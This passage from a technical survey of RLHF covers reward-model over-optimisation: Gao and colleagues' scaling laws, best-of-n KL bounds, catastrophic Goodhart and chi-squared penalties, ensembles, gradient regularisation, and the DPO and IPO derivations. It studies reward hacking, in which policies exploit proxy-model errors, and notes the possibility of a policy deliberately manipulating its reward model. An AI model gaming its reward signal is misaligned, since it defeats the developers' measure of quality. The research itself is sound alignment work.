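Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a summariser before the reward model's scores became useless. They trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL coefficient so that some policies stayed near the reference model and others drifted far from it. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the policies drifted further, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more, but raters liked them less. Eventually, the scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

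Over-optimisation can also happen without a learned reward. The researchers also optimised ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the learned reward.

Bai and colleagues plotted the reward model's score during training against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and got nearly straight lines. To see why, suppose a policy chooses between two equally likely responses, and training raises the probability of the better one from 0.5 to 0.55. The KL divergence is then 0.005 nats. If training raises the probability to 0.6 instead, the gain in expected reward doubles, but the KL divergence quadruples to 0.020 nats. For small changes, the gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. The researchers took the straight lines as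 a sign that most of RLHF training stays within this range of small changes.

However, a straight line of reward-model scores does not show that people like the responses. As a check that needed no new comparisons, Bai and colleagues split their existing ones in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but the second model's scores were lower later on. According to Lambert's *Over Optimization*, gains stopped transferring to the second model at about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust. The check can miss errors that both reward models share, and shared errors are likely when the same workers supplied all the comparisons.

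### A reward model in place of the raters

Finding where quality peaks requires measuring it at many points in training, and the differences can be small enough to require a great many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by treating a reward model's scores as the ground truth. This gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to compare pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

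The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10 per cent for testing. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and some used one with 6 billion. The researchers shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The gold model always chose the response it scored higher, so its labels were much less noisy than human ones. The researchers also tried drawing the labels at random according to the predicted probabilities, but the results were noisier. The design therefore measures only the error a proxy makes in learning from its labeller. It leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

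One of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how large that gap can be. The researchers sampled answers and picked the one that a small proxy scored highest. With ten samples, the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold score fell and then rose again, which shows that the smooth curves below appear only in averages over many prompts.

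### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs no further training of the policy, but the selected responses still follow a different distribution from the reference model's, and the KL divergence measures how far the two differ.

Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All $n$ samples fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the best one has a density of $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

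$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 16 samples, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. It gives 5.9 nats with 1,000 samples and 10 nats with 60,000. Gao and colleagues took the formula from Stiennon and colleagues, and many other researchers used it as an exact result.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The derivation above treats the scores as continuous, which assumes that no response can come up twice. Suppose instead that the reference model has only two responses, equally likely, and the reward model scores one higher. As $n$ grows, best-of-n gives the higher-scoring response almost every time, and its KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, gives 1.84 nats at $n = 16$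 and grows without limit.

The formula is accurate when the sampled responses are unlikely to repeat. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. A paragraph of text usually has a tiny probability, so the error is small unless $n$ is very large. The formula can be badly wrong for one-word answers, because a single answer can have a high probability.

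Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-n can beat a single sample from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as measured by the reward used for selection. This limit is 94 per cent with 16 samples and 99.9 per cent with 1,000, so most of the possible gain comes from the first 16 samples.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They found that the gold score $R$ follows a different curve for each method of optimisation:

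$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, with different values in the two formulas. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which was zero in almost all of these experiments.

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so it peaks when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these values of $d$ into the formulas for the curves gives the gold score at each peak.

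| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which all the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$ (4 nats, or about 147 samples) and returns to zero at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, also made up, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$ (7.4 nats). It then falls more slowly than it rose, and returns to its starting level only at about 55 nats.

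The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the gold scores well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well in their tests, but it must be wrong near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1 + d)$ removes the infinite slope but made the extrapolation substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, though these eventually grew roughly linearly with $d$, as Bai and colleagues had found.

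Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the peak gold score and to go past it. Best-of-n only selects from the initial policy's outputs, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

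### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all the proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Because the formula for the peak has $\beta$ in an exponent, a small drop in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way. In the made-up example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

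More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than collecting more. A proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 expected from chance. Four passes through those comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655.

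Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy apparently exploited the proxy's errors no more than the smaller one did, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

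Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using a classification of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then a response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 above average on gold, because noise accounts for half of its apparent advantage. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Under it, the average gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but still rises whenever the proxy score does. They associate this effect with $\alpha$.

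The eventual fall needs another explanation, and the researchers suggest extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after answers have become far too long. The researchers associate this effect with $\beta$, so the decline in $\beta$ would mean that larger reward models score unfamiliar text more reliably. This reading of the curves is plausible, but the experiments did not separate the two effects.

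*Scaling Laws* covers one family of models and one set of prompts, though the researchers saw visually similar results on a question-answering task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the gold-reward design again with newer models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), but they trained no policy with more than 3 billion parameters. Those experiments cannot show whether $\beta$ keeps falling in reward models a hundred times that size. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves could stop holding if a policy became capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which none of their own policies could do.

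### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty and varied its strength, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but its gold score was no higher. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, with the same gold score as an unpenalised policy at that divergence, so the penalty in this experiment was equivalent to stopping early.

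This fits the closed-form solution, which has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence. The derivation does not involve the gold reward, so there was no reason to expect that getting more proxy reward at a given divergence would also increase the gold reward.

The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, which were mostly PPO's defaults. PPO's clipping also slows drift from the initial policy, even without an explicit penalty. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, but cites no experiment for this.

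Ackermann and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. In one experiment, they stopped all their training runs early, based on how often the policy's responses beat reference responses on the training prompts. If a KL penalty had only the same effect as early stopping, runs with and without it should have done about equally well. But with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the win rate on new prompts rose from 20.6 per cent to only 21.7 per cent without a penalty, and to 27.6 per cent with one. They made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's clipping had no effect, and an explicit penalty may have mattered more than it would have with clipping. The two studies also differ in their models, data and judges, and neither establishes what a penalty does in general.

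### When a small KL divergence offers no protection

A penalty might still guarantee a good result, depending on the kind of errors the reward model makes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. They show that the result depends largely on how often the reference model produces responses with extremely large errors.

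A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which makes their distribution heavy-tailed. A policy could copy the reference model almost always, but produce a response with an error above $t$ with probability $10/t$. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for this tail and for a light tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$ instead of $1/t^3$.

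| Error $t$ | How often the policy exploits it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all of its responses stay as good or bad as before. The same is true of a gain of any size. Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed distribution. If the true value also has a light tail, it ends up no higher than the reference model's while the proxy reward goes to infinity, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. With a light-tailed reward, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise.

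The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow during ordinary training with a penalty. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In those systems, once the proxy reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme at some loss of quality would increase the reward more than exploiting less often would.

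They also prove that more optimisation eventually helps under certain assumptions. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the KL coefficient approaches zero.

To see which case applies, the researchers measured the tails of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that the larger model would score highest. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced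 it 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, but its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13 nats.

So the tails appear to be light, at least in these two models. But Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, which the positive result appears to rule out. The most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues also doubt the independence assumption. If a reward model favours length, for example, its error grows as answers get longer and worse. Light tails therefore rule out one kind of catastrophe but still allow ordinary over-optimisation.

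### Correlated rewards and the case for chi-squared

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace independence with a much weaker assumption. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. Instead of KL, they measure drift with the chi-squared divergence:

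$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

The reason for this choice is a short argument. Rescale both rewards so that under the reference policy they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and call them $z$ for the proxy and $z^*$ for the truth. Then

$$z = r z^* + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\; w$$

where $w$ is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the truth, also with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A policy can raise the proxy by raising $z^*$ or by raising $w$, and only the former is any use. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average of $w$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Putting this limit into the equation and rearranging gives

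$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z^*] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big)$$

Whenever the right-hand side is positive, the policy must have a higher true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If its chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's coefficient in the original units as $\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy, so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

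KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, whereas chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. As the exploits in the heavy-tailed example became rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, while the chi-squared divergence between the same two policies rose from about 100,000 to 100 million. Penalising chi-squared divergence therefore discourages exploits even when the policy uses them rarely.

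Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, reach a similar bound from the reward model's side. If $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution, the average error under a new policy is at most

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

where the divergence is now between the new policy's outputs and the data that trained the reward model. The earlier example of 1,000 responses, one of which the reward model overrated by 11 points, shows how this works. If the responses are equally common in the training data, the root-mean-square error is only 0.35. A policy that always gives the overrated response has a chi-squared divergence of 999, so the bound is 0.35 × 31.6, or 11. In this case the bound is exact. It assumes that every response the policy can give has some probability in the training data.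 Tang and colleagues also note that developers usually cannot measure $\epsilon$ from comparisons, because it is defined by the true reward.

The bounds hold for any finite variance, without requiring light tails or independence, but they are hard to satisfy. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent response one time in a million, and training raises that to half the time. The KL divergence is only about 6 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 250,000. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by 300 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. A penalty strong enough to give the guarantee would prevent most of the changes people want from RLHF.

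In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the coefficient and tested the chi-squared penalty in several environments with exploitable proxy rewards. They compared policies by their occupancy measure, which is how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, this is the distribution of prompt-response pairs. The chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward than the KL penalty, and its results depended less on the exact coefficient.

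### Fresh labels, early stopping and ensembles

The theory also supports collecting labels online, which keeps the reward model's training data close to the policy's outputs. Bai and colleagues attributed over-optimisation to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring responses, which their online labelling helped to reduce. Their final reward model predicted workers' choices correctly in 74 per cent of pairs from the original policies, but in only 67 per cent of pairs from the improved ones. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so a reward model needs to see many of them. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, the researchers collected data from several stages of training at once.

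Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this approach. Suppose developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If every round follows the same curve, and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The gain from retraining is $\beta d \ln k$. In the made-up example, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2.72$, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.36 to 3.24. The formula also implies that quality grows without limit as rounds are added, which cannot be right. This happens because short rounds use only the start of the curve, where the slope is unrealistically steep. The researchers expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round, but they did not test it. The formula does suggest that new labels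 help with the part of the problem described by $\beta$ but not the part described by $\alpha$.

Early stopping requires fewer resources, but developers need to know when to stop. The proxy score can't show them, because it is still rising when the policy's actual quality peaks. The straightforward method is to save copies of the policy during training and ask people to compare their outputs, as Bai and colleagues did. Scoring the outputs with a second reward model is cheaper, but that model may share the first one's errors.

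Researchers use ensembles of reward models to detect errors through disagreement between the models. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of three models, but later, more cautious versions may use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models give a good answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and give a nonsensical answer 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The nonsensical answer has the higher average, at 1.1, but its lowest score is far below the good answer's. Researchers who repeated the gold-reward experiment with cautious ensembles found less over-optimisation, even when they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters. But if all three models have learned to favour longer answers, they will all score a bad long answer too highly, and no disagreement will reveal the error.

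### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues tried to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, without tying it to the reference model. They start from the idea that the true quality of a response usually changes gradually. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. A policy that depends on such an error sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change to its parameters would cost it a lot of reward. The researchers therefore steer training towards flatter regions by maximising

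$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \big\| \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \big\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term penalises steep gradients. Computing its own gradient exactly would be expensive, so the software moves the parameters slightly along the policy gradient, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one of their setups, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

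They first tested the idea indirectly with reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. They trained summarisers with GRPO, which judges each response against the average score of several responses to the same prompt, and used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. In a run with resets, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's outputs as the gradient shrank late in each interval. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries from 62 to 78 per cent. Resets also helped two of the other three policies but made no real difference to the strongest.

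No fixed KL coefficient that the researchers tried matched the resets, even though resets and a weaker KL penalty can have the same optimum. Each interval multiplies the target distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, where $\beta$ is now the KL coefficient, so the optimum after ten intervals is the same as with a tenth of the coefficient. The difference must therefore come from the path that training takes.

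They then tested the explicit penalty on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response, with settings tuned separately for each method and model size.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
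| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, though it beat the KL penalty by less than two percentage points for the two smaller models. In repeats of the whole procedure with different 1.5-billion-parameter reward models, gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate one, resets did slightly better. Because the same model was both labeller and judge, the experiment, like the gold-reward design, cannot detect errors in the labels.

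The theory behind the method also does not apply directly to language models. The proof assumes continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies, and needs a measure of how close two actions are, which is hard to define for text. It also covers only errors that form sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could be wrong across a broad, flat region and that their penalty might then lead the policy there, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments. A reward model that overrates long answers might have this kind of error, because adding a sentence changes its score only a little.

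## From 2023: training on preferences without a separate reward model

A separate reward model adds to the compute RLHF needs, and in over-optimisation the policy exploits that model's errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO starts from the same KL-regularised objective as RLHF but trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with a supervised loss and no reinforcement learning.

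### Solving for the reward

The closed-form optimum gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues took its logarithm and solved for the reward instead:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores, and $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels:

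$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

The right-hand side now contains only probabilities that language models can compute. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and applying maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

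This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The worked example for the KL penalty had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, scores of 0, 1 and 2, and an optimal policy of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) at $\beta = 1$. That policy's implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original scores minus $\ln Z$ (1.03).

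DPO generates no text during training and needs two networks, the policy and the reference model, where PPO needs four. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its probabilities once, before training. The method also works with rankings of several responses, because $Z(x)$ cancels there too.

### What a training step does

Write $h$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$. Its gradient is

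$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta h)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward modelling, the factor $1 - \sigma(\beta h)$ makes the step larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

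At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $h$ is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the factor is 0.5. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the usual setting in the paper, and the preferred response becomes 20 times as likely as under the reference model while the rejected one becomes one-twentieth as likely. Then $h$ is 6.0, the loss is 0.438 and the factor is 0.35. The policy's odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of 400, but the implicit reward still gives the rater's choice a probability of only 0.65, so training continues to shift the odds towards the preferred response. If the two likelihoods had changed by the same ratios in the opposite directions, the factor would be 0.65.

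Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the factor, and found that the model could degenerate. One likely reason is that a log-probability has no lower limit, so without the factor a policy can keep improving its score on the training objective by making a rejected response ever less likely.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

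Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Among all the versions of a reward that differ only by a constant for each prompt, and so have the same optimal policy, exactly one has the form $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. But DPO and RLHF reach the same policy only under further conditions, even if PPO finds the best policy for its reward model.

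One condition is that the networks must be flexible enough to represent the optimum. Suppose raters prefer long recipes to short ones by odds of 3 to 1, and short emails to long ones by the same odds. Nine tenths of the comparisons are about recipes and the rest are about emails, but the prompts for reinforcement learning are half recipes and half emails. The reference model writes long and short answers equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. If the policy can treat recipes and emails differently, both methods triple the odds of a long recipe and of a short email. If the policy can only make all answers longer or all answers shorter, the methods give different results. DPO fits its dataset, in which 70 per cent of the choices favour the long answer, so it multiplies the odds of a long answer by 2.3, even for emails. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model weights the two kinds of prompt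 equally and does not change the odds of a long answer.

The comparisons must also cover the responses that the policy might give. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example with three responses, where one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Any policy that keeps A and B equally likely minimises the DPO loss. This includes the reference model itself and a policy of (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), which almost always gives C, a response no rater has seen. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 1.5 nats, but its loss is identical. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that such a loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, not how far either has moved from the reference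 model. In DPO, the KL constraint is only implicit, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Training does not measure the drift because it never samples from the policy.

A separate reward model has the same gap in its data, since those two comparisons don't determine a score for C. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, nevertheless argue that DPO is more vulnerable to this gap. They prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, and they give an example of a DPO solution that PPO cannot reach. In the example, DPO puts 90 per cent of its probability on a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. The example is weaker than it sounds, because Rafailov and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability, as any ordinary language model does.

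Their synthetic experiment is better evidence. It used eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and compared only some pairs of responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave unseen responses too high a reward, but PPO's explicit KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. That optimum then depends on which pairs the raters were shown as well as on their preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 90 per cent prefer A to C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three figures. If the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, either method at $\beta = 1$ multiplies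 the reference model's odds of A against C by 2.25. If it compares A with C directly and leaves out one of the other pairs, the factor is 9.

### Labels that look unanimous

Azar and colleagues identify another failure, which occurs even when the comparisons cover every response. If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't limit the gap between their scores, so the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ only slows convergence to this policy.

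Small samples of raters often look unanimous, even though real unanimity is rare. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and if each pair has only one label, every pair looks unanimous.

RLHF has the same optimum in theory, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it copes better because reward models never fit the data perfectly. Regularisation keeps the gap between the scores of A and B finite. If the gap is 3, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of A against B by about 20, and the KL penalty still has an effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also notes that removing the reward model removes this protection.

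Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what the objective rewards. They write a general objective, the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus the KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that raters prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy $\mu$. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is the RLHF objective. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising $p$ from 98 to 99 per cent counts for as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses $p$ itself, which cannot exceed 1. It has a supervised loss of its own:

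$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO keeps pushing $h$ upwards, whereas IPO's gradient reverses once $h$ passes a target value. The table shows where each loss settles at $\beta = 0.1$ if A and B are the only responses and there are enough labels to measure the share of raters who prefer A.

| Raters who prefer A | $h$ under DPO | $h$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
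| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

When $h$ is 5, the policy's odds of A against B are 148 times the reference model's. Developers can tighten this limit by raising $\beta$, but with DPO they lose this control when the labels look unanimous.

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single optimum if the comparisons cover every response that the reference model can give. That is never true for text, so IPO does not solve the coverage problem. Its optimum also depends on $\mu$, which the formula keeps separate from the reference model, so *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study the effect of sampling. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 90 per cent prefer B to C and 55 per cent prefer A to C. IPO favours B over A if $\mu$ mostly produces C, because B wins more often against C, but it favours A if $\mu$ mostly produces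 B.

### Falling probability of the preferred response

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. This can happen because the loss depends only on $h$. Suppose two responses each start with a probability of 0.01. If training lowers the preferred one to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.0001, then $h$ is 3.9, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.517. The probability taken from these two responses goes to others, which could be better or worse than both.

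*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a reason to expect some decline in the log-probability of preferred responses. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, so they resemble its own outputs. The average of $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's outputs is the negative of the forward KL divergence, so it is never positive. Any change to the policy therefore tends to lower the average log-probability of preferred responses. In the experiments, quality rose at first as this average fell, and then declined, so a moderate fall is compatible with improvement. The KL argument is weaker for preferred responses that the reference model would rarely write.

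One repair adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response:

$$\ell(\theta) = \ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \alpha \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

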